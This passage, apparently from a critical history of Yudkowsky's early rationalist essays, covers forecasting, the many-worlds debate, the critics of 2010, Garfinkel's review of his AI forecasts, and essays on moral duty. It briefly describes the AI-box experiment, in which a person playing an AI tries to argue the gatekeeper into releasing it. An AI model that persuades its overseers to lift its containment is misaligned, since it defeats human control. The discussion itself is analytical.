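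In a bracketed remark, Yudkowsky stipulates that the value of an excuse grows with the logarithm of the time spent on it, so each doubling of the time adds the same amount. If the pundit gives an outcome probability *p* and spends *t* minutes on it, one more minute there is worth about *p*/*t*. The best plan makes that ratio the same for all three outcomes, since otherwise he could gain by moving a minute from one to another. With 100 minutes to divide, this means *t* = 100*p*. A pundit who puts "up" at 50 per cent, "down" at 40 and "same" at 10 should spend 50, 40 and 10 minutes on them.

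One reader rightly complained that the logarithm came with no justification. If the value of an excuse grew in proportion to the time spent preparing it, the pundit should spend all 100 minutes on "up". This does not undermine the main point that anyone who divides a limited resource among possible futures is acting on something like probabilities, whether or not he writes them down.

This doesn't make the probabilities reliable. The pundit can draw on daily experience of the bond market, but nobody had ever observed a superintelligence. In the essay, the pundit wonders whether he might end up using pairs of numbers, which he would call "DS for Dexter-Sinister". This is a dig at Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival method that gives each claim two numbers to separate evidence against it from a lack of evidence. That distinction matters most when evidence is scarce, as it was for superintelligence.

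Readers could put the essay to use right away. In *Recitation instructors, TV pundits, and Poincare* (December 2007), a mathematics instructor applied it to calculus classes that ran mostly on students' questions. Like the pundit, the instructor had to decide which questions to prepare for and which to work out on the spot.

### Jokes, parables and confessions

Yudkowsky often began with a claim that was hard to dispute. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter drafted for a book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, opens, "All else being equal, not many people would prefer to destroy the world." It then argues that even reckless scientists and faceless corporations need a world in which to pursue their goals, so anyone who does destroy it will probably be surprised. Within a few lines, the reader has agreed that good intentions are not enough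 to protect the world.

He was just as plain when he disagreed with experts, and his main example was quantum mechanics. In the mathematics of the theory, a particle can be in a combination of several states at once. According to many textbooks, a measurement makes all but one of them vanish, which physicists call collapse. In the many-worlds interpretation, every state continues in its own branch of the universe. Yudkowsky thought many-worlds was clearly the better theory and that physicists had clung to collapse because it came first.

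He made the case with a parable, which LessWrong later summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] If Many-Worlds Had Come First*. On an alternative Earth, physicists have always applied the quantum laws at every scale. A theorist called Huve now proposes collapse, and an older colleague patiently explains why no journal will take him seriously. The parable makes a respectable theory look like a crank's new idea, so collapse gets no credit for having come first. In *Collapse Postulates* Yudkowsky listed the ways in which collapse would differ from everything else in physics, including faster-than-light influence. He asked whether it would have to kill a "god-damned puppy" before physicists rejected it.

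Yudkowsky's posts on quantum mechanics were exciting to read, and they taught that a careful outsider with the right method could catch the professionals in a mistake. But few readers could check the physics. A philosopher of science sympathetic to Bayesian methods found no argument for many-worlds in one of the posts, only links to earlier ones. A later commenter objected that many working physicists don't regard collapse as a physical event, so Yudkowsky was attacking a view they didn't hold.

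Supporters of many-worlds like to compare it to the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the inference to many-worlds much more "brittle". He pointed out that everyone knows evidence of a real physical collapse would undo many-worlds, while it is hard to imagine a discovery that would put the Earth back at the centre.

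Yudkowsky had also given his readers a rule for when to put their own judgement above other people's. Zahra (2009), a blogger who summarized each of the essays in a line, wrote that the one on modesty advises taking account of what others think, "but not symmetrically, if they are not epistemic peers". An epistemic peer is someone as well informed as you are and as good at reasoning about the question. The rule is sensible, but you have to decide for yourself who your peers are, and overconfidence distorts that kind of judgement.

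The essays drew some of their authority from probability theory. Zahra's summary of another essay was that you may say "I don't know" for practical purposes but should still have a probability distribution. According to LessWrong's *2008 Articles/Summaries*, Bayesians expect rationality to be mathematics, "self consistent, neat, even beautiful", and anyone who seems to find a flaw in mathematics should first suspect a mistake in their own algebra. That is good advice about algebra, but a theorem of probability only gives a way to get from some probabilities to others. Readers who doubted Yudkowsky's view of AI were doubting his starting probabilities, but they could easily come away feeling that they had disputed the theorem.

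Yudkowsky also confessed to mistakes. In *My Wild and Reckless Youth* he recalled answering a mysterious question with a mysterious answer, which he called "by far, the most embarrassing mistake I made in my life", but he declined to say what it was. About a year later, he explained in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that the question had mainly been about morality.

A writer who is embarrassed by his old mistakes is easier to trust about his present views. The confession also implied a criticism of other people. Young Yudkowsky had been a good "Traditional Rationalist", with the ordinary habits of a careful scientist, and these habits hadn't prevented his mistakes. This implied that scientists who still relied on them had got no further than he had as a teenager. When LessWrong reposted the essay for discussion, in *[SEQ RERUN] My Wild and Reckless Youth*, a reader pointed out a "crushing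 irony". Yudkowsky had complained that scientists learn to think from the life stories of famous physicists, but he was teaching the lesson with a story from his own life.

People probably kept reading because Yudkowsky promised that they could become more rational. The second day after Overcoming Bias opened, he posted an essay comparing rationality to a martial art. He argued that anyone with a brain can learn to use it properly, just as anyone with a hand can learn to make a fist. Another essay was called "Tsuyoku Naritai!", Japanese for "I want to become stronger". A reader named SarahC, whose reaction appears in *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), was used to hearing that humility was the best virtue, and found it moving to learn "that you can get farther than you think".

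One weakness of the comparison with fighting, mentioned in the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] The Martial Art of Rationality*, is that skill at reasoning is harder to verify. A karate student who overrates himself soon loses a fight, but someone who overrates his judgement about the distant future may never find out.

In *Rat Traps*, the critic Sheon Han describes both the appeal of this writing and its limits. He discovered the Sequences in 2015 and was hooked. Yudkowsky reasons aloud in steps so small that each is hard to reject, and Han writes that when the writing is at its best, the ideas fall into place "like dominos". Han also thinks style affects what people believe, because they stop noticing a truth once they have heard it too often in the same words.

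Han reread Yudkowsky years later and found him condescending. In a newer essay on universal basic income, Yudkowsky's "friends" raise exactly the objection he wants to answer, in a single paragraph of 181 words. He answers with a story about an imaginary country and makes little use of research on the subject. Parables always carry the risk that the objection will be chosen to suit the answer, since the same person writes both.

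### Davis on content and charisma

The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008. By Horgan's own account, the interview went badly because he took Yudkowsky for a follower of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had made the Singularity famous. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan corrected himself and called Yudkowsky "no one's follower", but he also heard "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's prose.

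The best-known insider's explanation of Yudkowsky's influence starts from the difference between him and Kurzweil. In August 2025, Davis (2025), a LessWrong writer who had come to the group through Overcoming Bias, wrote to Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter writing a book about the community. Metz had been comparing belief in the Singularity to religion. Davis replied that the comparison fits Kurzweil's books much better, but Kurzweil never attracted such a following, and he didn't think Yudkowsky was that much more charismatic. He argued that the content of Yudkowsky's essays was "recognizably credible to Silicon Valley types", while immortality and nanotechnology on their own sounded like a story of salvation. Yudkowsky therefore first had to teach people how to reason about the future before they would listen to him about AI.

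Davis used "Focus Your Uncertainty" to show Metz what he meant. Metz had once told an interviewer that since nobody knows the future, "we can make any claim we want". Davis answered that people can hold uncertain beliefs and keep score. If someone calls ten things 70 per cent likely, about seven should happen. He added that this works for things that have never happened, including an AI catastrophe. It does in principle, but nobody can keep score on catastrophes that end the world, so readers had to judge Yudkowsky by his other forecasts or by his arguments.

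Vassar offered a less flattering explanation when he met Davis and Metz that October. He said Kurzweil's predictions had sounded ridiculous and come true, while Yudkowsky's reputation had risen faster "without a similar set of vindicated predictions". Investors call returns from a rising market beta and returns from skill alpha, and Vassar said the beta on doom was greater than the alpha on being right. In his view, Yudkowsky had benefited from a growing demand for warnings.

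That may explain his fame in the 2020s, but it can't explain 2008, when there was hardly any market for warnings about AI. Davis's account is more convincing for that earlier period. But if technical people found the content so credible, they should have been the easiest to win over, and many weren't.

### The LessWrong critics of 2010

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a graduate student in pure mathematics who wrote on LessWrong as multifoliaterose reported that most of the smart people he knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. They had come across statements like Yudkowsky's account of what would happen if a meteorite hit him: Vassar would take over responsibility "for seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would be tasked with recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up.

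Multifoliaterose argued that when people hear an unbelievable claim from someone who also talks about existential risk, they think less of the whole subject. Yudkowsky could therefore be increasing the risk he was trying to reduce, even if everything he said was true. Multifoliaterose advised donors to withhold their money until the institute's staff were more careful. Shulman accepted that there had been some harm but thought the institute's overall effect was positive. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, whose background and temperament should have made them an easy convert, thought the complaint was, if anything, an understatement.

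Four days later, in *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, multifoliaterose turned to the essays themselves. In "Tsuyoku Naritai!" Yudkowsky had told readers to "take no pride in your confession that you too are biased", since the point was to have less to confess. Multifoliaterose thought this was bad psychology, because people do what makes them feel good and won't doubt themselves unless they take some pride in it. In high school he had believed that God had sent him to save the human race, and he knew how such a belief could reinforce itself.

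A commenter who also worked on Friendly AI argued that several claims together imply that one person's work matters more than almost anyone else's: the world is in danger, Friendly AI is possible and would help, this person contributes to it, and most people don't. Only the claim about his contribution concerns the person, so critics who call the conclusion a delusion of grandeur have to show that he contributes nothing or that the claims about the world are false. The commenter did think Yudkowsky overrated his own technical contribution, though less than multifoliaterose supposed, and noted that Yudkowsky never claimed success was assured.

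Multifoliaterose later took back part of his case. That October, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he admitted that he had lectured the institute on public relations and then damaged his own credibility with clumsy posts. In 2014 he added a note saying he had relied on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute. He still thought the concerns were legitimate, but less important than they had seemed.

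XiXiDu, a German reader with little formal education, could follow the site's arguments one at a time but couldn't tell whether they had any basis. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* he called the whole structure "a castle in the air". "What do you expect me to do, just believe Eliezer Yudkowsky?" he asked. He objected that people were giving considerable sums even though there was no peer review or outside examination. He also asked why Vinge, Hanson, Kurzweil and Minsky weren't doing everything they could to warn people if the danger was so clear.

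Yudkowsky's reply was long and rather impatient. He said that XiXiDu hadn't read enough to judge, and told him to read the debate with Hanson, which fills 741 pages as a book. He argued that the lack of peer review proved little, because scientists would gain no prestige from reviewing such long arguments. He said the essays on quantum mechanics would show XiXiDu that what looked like a castle in the air was "nailed down with shocking solidity". He also said that XiXiDu couldn't wait for better data, because "suspending judgment is not a realistic policy".

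The last point is a good one, and the example of the pundit with his 100 minutes illustrates it. A donor who gives nothing has also made a decision. The appeal to quantum mechanics is much weaker. If Aaronson is right that many-worlds is a brittle inference, it is poor support for other claims, and in any case being right about physics does not make a person right about AI.

Yudkowsky and XiXiDu also disagreed about the structure of the argument. XiXiDu thought it depended on a series of claims that all had to be true. If there are five claims and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 33 per cent. Yudkowsky thought there were many separate arguments for the same conclusion, any one of which would be enough. If three independent arguments each have a 30 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 66 per cent.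 But most of Yudkowsky's arguments shared the premise that an AI could improve itself quickly, so they weren't independent.

Hanson, at least, was more worried than XiXiDu supposed. According to a commenter in the same discussion, he put the chance that a small group's AI would suddenly take over the world at about 1 per cent, and the total existential risk from AI at between 1 and 50 per cent. He thought this was enough to make the problem worth working on, even though he rejected Yudkowsky's account of how an AI catastrophe would happen.

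### Garfinkel's review of the forecasts

XiXiDu had wanted something an outsider could check, and old forecasts can be checked. Ben Garfinkel (2022) reviewed Yudkowsky's in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, after Yudkowsky published an essay that treated extinction by AI as almost certain. Garfinkel worked on AI risk himself and put the danger this century at a few per cent. He posted the review on 19 June 2022 on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. He called his examples cherry-picked and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He concluded that people should trust Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more than those of anyone else who was smart and had thought about the subject for a long time.

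The oldest example is Yudkowsky's 1999 warning about nanotechnology, which he expected "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also sponsored a new programming language, Flare, for building this AI. Flare's documentation from that year included the claim that "Flare is really good" and could solve problems that other languages realistically couldn't. Garfinkel found little sign that this early technical work had been useful to anyone.

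Defenders thought it unfair to quote what Yudkowsky wrote at twenty. One compared it to digging up someone's high-school essays, and pointed out that the 2001 forecast came with the words "only a guess" and depended on funding. Yudkowsky's website has long told visitors to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel didn't accept the comparison to high-school essays, because few twenty-year-olds decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, found an organisation in response and devote years of their lives to it. The forecast also closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022.

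In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team's AI as "a brain in a box in a basement", needing very little computing power. Hanson stressed computing power and accumulated content. Garfinkel thought the following years had favoured Hanson, because modern AI has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

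Garfinkel also reported that Yudkowsky had thought economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, but qualified this considerably in a footnote. The number was Hanson's, and Yudkowsky had answered that it "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end, once an AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected some years of work before the critical point. Several defenders still believed in a sudden jump and did not think steady progress so far had refuted it. It had not, but it had shown that getting there required vast data centres and could not be done in a basement.

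By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50 per cent. Garfinkel thought the published case had too many gaps to support that estimate, especially if AI improved gradually. One defender thought the case was rigorous enough and denied that it had ever required AI to improve suddenly.

In 2016 Yudkowsky gave prominence to what are called coherence arguments, which start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of something. Yudkowsky concluded that a powerful AI would probably look like a single-minded maximiser. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that almost any behaviour, even twitching at random, maximises something, so the theorem on its own predicts very little. Garfinkel found this convincing. Defenders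 answered that Yudkowsky had never rested his case on the theorem alone.

Garfinkel's final complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly learned from these misses. He had written a great deal about his early mistakes, but mostly about how long it took him to see that AI was dangerous. Defenders pointed to a dialogue in which he mocks a "teenaged futurist" who in 1999 predicted "nanowar, before 2015". His character explains that nobody put probability distributions on forecasts then because "I haven't told them to do that yet!" The line is partly a joke, but another commenter replied that Hanson had been writing about bets on scientific questions since 1990, and several people in the discussion said they had learned to use probabilities from others.

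Garfinkel later said that he had not really defended his claim about how far people should trust Yudkowsky, and that he should have either done so or called the post "some evidence". He also should have explained that he picked the examples that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. He would have said more clearly that he objected to very high confidence in a sudden jump at a time when the arguments had obvious gaps, and he might have dropped the coherence example. He stood by his main finding, a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

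Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Garfinkel. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought he had been among the best few thinkers in the world on a very hard topic. Ngo argued that people with cleaner records had mostly avoided making big claims, and that anyone who makes such claims in a new field will get some wrong. He thought that trusting someone's judgment is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities matter much less.

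Shah disagreed, and gave the example of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone, which only matters in the long run if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. Someone who thinks AI is 99.99 per cent likely to do so should divide the value of that work by 10,000, while someone who says 50 per cent should divide it by two. A funder who takes the wrong number from Yudkowsky could misjudge that value by a factor of 5,000.

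Ngo replied that people should not copy Yudkowsky's numbers one at a time. He suggested correcting for the overconfidence and then giving Yudkowsky's whole outlook some weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the ideas behind a project and everyone else gives them 10 per cent. Halving his figure to 45 and giving it 30 per cent of the weight produces 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10, or about 20 per cent. The project then looks about twice as good as it did without his view, which is a modest change.

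This works when someone is deciding whether a strange idea deserves a hearing, and Yudkowsky had been right that AI risk deserved one. It helps the funder in Shah's example less. Halving 99.99 per cent gives about 50 per cent, but nothing in Yudkowsky's record shows that half is the right correction, and the answer depends almost entirely on the size of the correction.

### Whether confidence was a fault

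Wei Dai has also charged Yudkowsky with overconfidence. The usual reply, which has some merit, is that Yudkowsky hedged more than people remember. He called the 2001 date a guess. His essay settling on an interpretation of quantum mechanics is titled *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*. Even at LessWrong's height, he thought humanity had about a 50% chance. In 2008 he wrote that he had met the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose approach to AI he disliked, and found him impressively intelligent and original.

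But he hedged his dates more than the premises he wanted people to act on. In the 1999 essay that Garfinkel quotes, he called the date of nanotechnology "my own guess" but its deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty", and his case for building an AI urgently rested on that misuse. His tone mattered too, since few readers who got as far as the passage about the puppy will have come away thinking that many-worlds was only a best guess.

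Strictly speaking, a person is overconfident if the things he calls 90 per cent likely happen less than 90 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky has seldom given numbers for events that others could check. He has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and worried that his intuitions about timing would only get stupider if he put them into probabilities. That is a respectable view, but without such numbers nobody can work out whether he is overconfident in this sense.

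In 2026 Yudkowsky said that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later started a hedge fund, had once asked him why he paid no attention to all the smart people who expected powerful AI much later than he did. Many of them worked at or followed Open Philanthropy, a large funder whose forecasts at the time centred on about 2050. Yudkowsky said he replied that he did not consider those people his epistemic peers. He had given his readers the same rule in December 2006.

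AI has since advanced so quickly that 2050 looks much too late, and Yudkowsky did well to ignore them on this question. He had trusted his own judgement in the same way in 1999, when he understood Drexler to be suggesting 2013 for nanotechnology but preferred 2010 himself. Both years passed without the nanotechnology that either man had in mind.

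## How the essays turned agreement into a personal duty

A reader could accept the whole argument about AI, trust Yudkowsky's judgement, and still do nothing. Most people agree that malaria kills children, but few change careers because of it. In 2007 and 2008 Yudkowsky wrote several essays about the gap between agreeing that something matters and acting on it. He said little about AI in most of them, but they left many readers feeling that they personally should do something about its dangers.

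### Two thousand birds

Yudkowsky started from a finding in experimental psychology. His essay *Scope Insensitivity* describes a survey in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds were in danger, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The groups offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

People respond in much the same way when the victims are human. In another study, researchers raised the supposed risk from chlorinated drinking water about six hundredfold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per thousand people. The amount people would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. People also gave far more support to a plan to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

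There are two common explanations. One is that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and pay according to how much the picture upsets them, so the number of birds makes no difference. The other is that they are paying for the pleasant feeling of having helped, and the amount they will pay for it doesn't depend on the number of birds either. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who wants to help effectively has to think with the part of the brain that processes numbers.

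One reader objected that the answers might be sensible. Someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans can't pay $1 million to save 100,000, and may be offering a fair share of the cost. That could explain some of the results about money, but it doesn't explain the refugee result, since the number of lives saved was the same in both versions.

Later in May 2007 Yudkowsky added a moral claim to these psychological ones. He argued that a man who has just pulled one child off the railway tracks can't excuse himself from saving a second by saying he has already done a wonderful thing. In the same way, a philanthropist with $10 million shouldn't spend it on a disease that afflicts a hundred people if the money has an equal chance of curing one that kills ten thousand. Yudkowsky thought the duty to save as many lives as possible was as strong as the duty to save anyone at all.

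### Four hundred lives or five hundred

His best-known slogan comes from "Circular Altruism", a January 2008 essay that he later reworked for a book under the title *Feeling Moral*. In it he imagines that something is killing people and that there are enough resources for only one of two plans. The first will certainly save 400 lives. The second has a 90 per cent chance of saving 500 and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody.

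Most people choose the first plan. But the second saves 450 lives on average (0.9 × 500), which is 50 more than the first. If exactly 500 people are in danger, the same plans can be described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 100 people will certainly die. Under the second, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 10 per cent chance that all 500 do, an average of 50 deaths. Most people who hear this version prefer the second plan. Someone whose preference changes with the wording could pay to swap one plan for the other and then pay to swap back, which is why Yudkowsky called this kind of altruism circular.

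Yudkowsky was impatient with readers who found the calculation too cold-blooded. Qualia Computing's *In Praise of Systematic Empathy* (2016) quotes him telling them that their discomfort "isn't even a feather in the scales, when a life is at stake", and that they should "just shut up and multiply".

Many readers argued back. Some pointed out that the 500 might be the last people on Earth, in which case losing all of them would be far more than five times as bad as losing 100. Yudkowsky had ruled this out by assuming that each life counts the same. Others would multiply lives by probability if they faced the choice repeatedly, but preferred certainty if they faced it only once. A commenter called Unknown answered that other people face such choices too. If a thousand rescuers all choose certainty, they save 400,000 people, and if they all gamble, they save about 450,000.

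That reply works well for a thousand separate emergencies but less well for human extinction, because there is only one Earth and nothing to average over. Still, Unknown compared saving four lives for certain with a chance of about nine in ten billion of saving five billion, which comes to 4.5 lives on average. He said he would once have saved the four, but Yudkowsky had converted him to taking the gamble. Another reader, Zubon, observed that Yudkowsky had already made this kind of choice in his own career. Yudkowsky could almost certainly have prevented several deaths within a year by working as a firefighter or on clean water in rural Africa, but he had chosen the small chance of averting a much larger disaster.

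Yudkowsky also argued in "Circular Altruism" that it would be better to torture one person for fifty years than for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in one eye. Many readers who had accepted his argument about the 450 lives rejected this one. One replied that a speck of dust counted as exactly zero on his scale for torture, so no number of specks could add up to torture.

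A few days later, in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky replied that people who refuse to reason this way run into contradictions and circular preferences. A reader of Overcoming Bias was unconvinced and thought that Yudkowsky had two preferences, one for actions that feel good and one for mathematical proportion, and that the slogan only reflected which was stronger.

### Dividing instead of multiplying

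Wei Dai developed a similar doubt in "Shut Up and Divide?" (2010). LessWrong users had been debating the case of Amanda Knox, an American student convicted of murder in Italy, and Dai wondered why it didn't interest him. He realised that he and Yudkowsky had noticed the same inconsistency between their concern for one person and their concern for humanity, but had resolved it in opposite ways. Yudkowsky had multiplied his concern for one person by the population of the world. Dai had started from his limited concern for humanity and decided it was crazy to care much about any stranger he happened to hear of. Both methods seemed to have worked, since Yudkowsky had devoted his life to humanity and Dai could easily ignore the news about Knox.

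The bird survey can be used to argue for either a high or a low value per bird. Eighty dollars for 2,000 birds is four cents a bird, which makes 200,000 birds worth $8,000. But $88 for 200,000 birds is less than a twentieth of a cent each, which makes the first 2,000 worth 88 cents. Both sets of prices are consistent, and the survey gives no reason to prefer either.

In an earlier essay, Dai had compared scope insensitivity to boredom. Nobody enjoys a film as much on the hundredth viewing as on the first, and nobody considers this a mistake. Readers replied that the film is the same every time, whereas the hundredth stranger is a different person who doesn't want to die. One suggested trusting a feeling if it persists when you think about it more clearly. Concern for a drowning child usually passes this test, while indifference to a billion people often does worse because it comes largely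 from being unable to picture them.

A commenter on the effective altruism forum later suggested that feelings grow in proportion to the number of people involved, up to a few hundred, about the size of a tribe. On this view, people should trust what they feel about small groups and extend it to large ones. But humans' tribal past also suggests that these feelings evolved for relatives and neighbours, so it isn't obvious that they should extend to strangers.

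Dai's reply refutes the claim that consistency alone demands enormous concern for humanity. It doesn't show that dividing is right, and he didn't say it was. A reader who would be ashamed to walk past a drowning child still has a reason to multiply. But the reader learns only how much good an action would do by multiplying, and still has to decide how much of their own life they owe to strangers. Another LessWrong user was happy to say that he would rather spend £99 out of every £100 on himself. He pitied anyone who gave all six billion people the same weight as themselves, but was glad that such people existed.

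Dai didn't lose interest in AI, either. He worked on problems that bore on Friendly AI because, he said, they happened to interest him.

### Something to protect

Eight days after "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky (2008) retold the story of the 500 people in *Something to Protect*, but this time one of them is your daughter and you don't know which. The safe plan saves 400 of the 500, so it gives her an 80 per cent chance of surviving, while the gamble gives her 90 per cent. A parent who sees this will take the gamble, and Yudkowsky thought an altruist should do the same, since everyone in the crowd is somebody's son or daughter.

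Most of the essay is about how people become rational. Yudkowsky noticed that heroes in Japanese fiction often draw their power from a person they need to protect. In American comics, the hero gets his powers first, from a radioactive spider bite for example, and then looks for something to do with them. Yudkowsky thought the Japanese order was closer to real life. He had grown up believing he ought to be rational, and this had made him somewhat more rational than average. He went further only once he had something to do that mattered more to him than his pride or his life.

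Yudkowsky warned his readers against choosing a good cause by personal taste. "Learn how to multiply, and perhaps you will recognize a drastically important cause," he wrote.

Yudkowsky didn't say what his own cause was, and the first commenter guessed AI. The next suspected that the blog was ultimately a way to attract libertarians and people who hoped to live for a very long time, and to label everyone else irrational. Yudkowsky answered that saying what he had at stake would have turned the essay into "overt propaganda", and told the reader to look at his website. He returned to the subject in February 2009. According to the summary in MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect*, his cause was "a future that's a lot better than the present", rather than Friendly AI as such.

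*Something to Protect* treated having no important cause as a sign that you hadn't got very far as a rationalist. This worried a reader called Nominull, who desperately wanted to believe true things but had nothing else that felt so important. "Am I just doomed?" he asked. Yudkowsky said he couldn't answer from experience, because his own cause "just fell into my lap". Another reader pointed out that if you gamble with people's lives and everyone dies, people will hold you responsible, whatever the odds were. Yudkowsky replied that if this really bothered him, he hadn't found his something to protect yet.

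That answer was hard to argue with, since any hesitation could count as a lack of commitment. But not all readers pushed one another towards AI. One told those without a cause that the people they loved were enough of a cause. Years later, when someone asked Nominull why decreasing existential risk wasn't "incredibly important" to him, other users voted the question down to minus 2.

### Nobody else is coming

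In early October 2008 Yudkowsky addressed the idea that somebody else would surely deal with the problem. He had grown up in an Orthodox Jewish family and had long since stopped believing in God. But in *Beyond the Reach of God* he wrote that he had still assumed, without ever putting it into words, that humanity would not be allowed to die out.

He tried to cure himself of this with a thought experiment about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The grid can carry out any computation, so in principle it could contain thinking beings. If you ran a version in which these beings suffered horribly, a kind God could reach into your computer and stop it. But not even God could change what mathematically follows from a given starting pattern. In that mathematical world, a tyrant can torture innocent people and die happy,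 because no rule prevents it. Yudkowsky then suggested to his readers that their own world was like this.

This is a good argument against assuming that things will turn out all right. It doesn't show that extinction is likely, or that any particular reader can do something about it. Yudkowsky wrote that a twelfth-century peasant could have done nothing to escape death, however well he understood his situation. But readers could easily conclude that it was up to them to act. One reader wrote on Overcoming Bias that "We are the only adults", and thought that despair was pointless and that the right question was "what can I do to make it better".

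Yudkowsky didn't ask this of everyone. He advised people who cared most about being happy to sign up for cryonics, wear a seatbelt, and perhaps donate now and then to an organisation working on existential risk. He explained that the rest of the essay was for readers with something to protect. After what he had written in January, few readers will have wanted to count themselves in the first group.

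A few days later, in *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, he distinguished a desperate effort from an extraordinary one. A desperate effort, *isshokenmei* in Japanese, means working as if your life were at stake. It may help you lift more than usual, but not a truck. For that you need an extraordinary effort, which means doing something nobody taught you and other people may not understand.

People often told Yudkowsky that his work was futile because big companies or the military would build the first AIs. He disagreed, but said that if he had believed it, he wouldn't have shrugged and gone on his way. Others advised him to get a doctorate and publish ordinary papers first. He thought this would take at least ten years and wondered whether they really believed humanity could survive "if every single person does everything the ordinary, normal, default way".

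It probably couldn't, if Yudkowsky was right about the danger. He said he needed only a tiny fraction of six billion people to behave differently. But a reader who has got this far will naturally wonder whether he is one of them, and an ordinary career starts to look like leaving the job to somebody else. Yudkowsky added that extraordinary efforts are more dangerous than desperate ones. Someone trying to move a truck may tear a muscle by straining too hard, but may blow up the truck and the bystanders by trying a clever idea. One reader thought this boldness was hard to reconcile with Friendly AI, which had to work perfectly the first time.

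Yudkowsky published *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* the next day. He now objected to trying itself, because someone who sets out to do his best can do his best and still fail. His example was the AI-box experiment, in which the gatekeeper can win by typing "no" for two hours. To get out of the box, he said, the person playing the AI has to stay aware of every reason why he can't succeed and intend to succeed anyway. He called Friendly AI impossible in the same sense, meaning that no ordinary effort would achieve it, not that anyone had proved it couldn't be done.

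He also refused to estimate how likely he was to succeed, or how likely humanity was to survive, because any estimate would be "wildly unstable". This was honest, but it left the case for joining him incomplete. The choice between saving 400 and 500 lives is easy because the reader knows that the chance of saving the 500 is 90 per cent. A reader deciding whether to devote his life to Friendly AI knew how many lives were at stake, but had no probability to multiply that number by.

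Yudkowsky wrote openly about how this kind of effort had hurt him. After he won his first two AI-box experiments, people began offering him thousands of dollars to play. He played three more, winning one and losing two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he was losing. Defeat "wrecked me for that day and the day afterward", he wrote, and he told his readers to save such effort for very special occasions.

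### Cults and clever reasons

Yudkowsky knew that people with an urgent cause often behave badly. In December 2007 he had written a series of essays about cults, including one called "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult". He argued that any group with a goal naturally drifts towards admiring its leaders, despising outsiders and punishing doubt. A good cause does not prevent this, he argued, and a group has to resist the drift for as long as it exists.

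He described two of the ways it happens. In what he called an affective death spiral, people admire an idea so much that they readily believe any further claim in its favour, and each new claim makes them admire it more. He compared the other to the cooling of a liquid as its fastest molecules escape. When events embarrass a group, its most sceptical members leave first, and without their restraint the group becomes more extreme.

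On 14 October 2008, less than a week after telling his readers to do the impossible, Yudkowsky published "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He argued that among our ancestors, people who seized power generally gained from it, whether or not the tribe did. They were also more persuasive if they sincerely believed they would rule for everyone's benefit. In his view, we have inherited their talent for such beliefs, so anyone who concludes that they must lie or cheat to save the world should suspect that conclusion, however good the reasoning seems.

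Suppose a lie would save ten lives if your reasoning is right and lead to five deaths if it is wrong. If you trust your reasoning completely, you should lie. But if people who reach this conclusion are right only one time in ten, lying loses an average of 3.5 lives (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5). A flat rule against lying then does better than deciding case by case. Yudkowsky called such rules ethical injunctions, and he wanted people to obey them even when they could see no flaw in the argument for an exception.

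These were sensible precautions, and someone who follows them is less likely to harm other people for the sake of the cause. They gave believers much less protection, because a rule against lying or stealing doesn't limit how many evenings, how much money or how many friendships a person gives up.

### The altruist's burden

Some people who took the duty seriously found it very hard to live with. Under Wei Dai's essay on boredom, one commenter wrote that a charity could save a life for about $1,000, so spending that money on anything else amounted to sentencing someone to death. The commenter found this really disturbing, and it had led to thoughts of suicide as a way of leaving money to charity. Another reader answered that someone so committed to helping people could do a great deal of good by staying alive.

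In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, posted on 22 July 2010, the frequent LessWrong contributor Roko used the economics of politics to explain the strain. A tariff on sugar makes a few growers rich and costs each shopper a few pennies, so the growers lobby for it and the shoppers don't bother to object. An altruist is in the opposite position, because he takes time and money away from a few people close to him, who notice and resent it, and spreads the benefit over billions who will never know.

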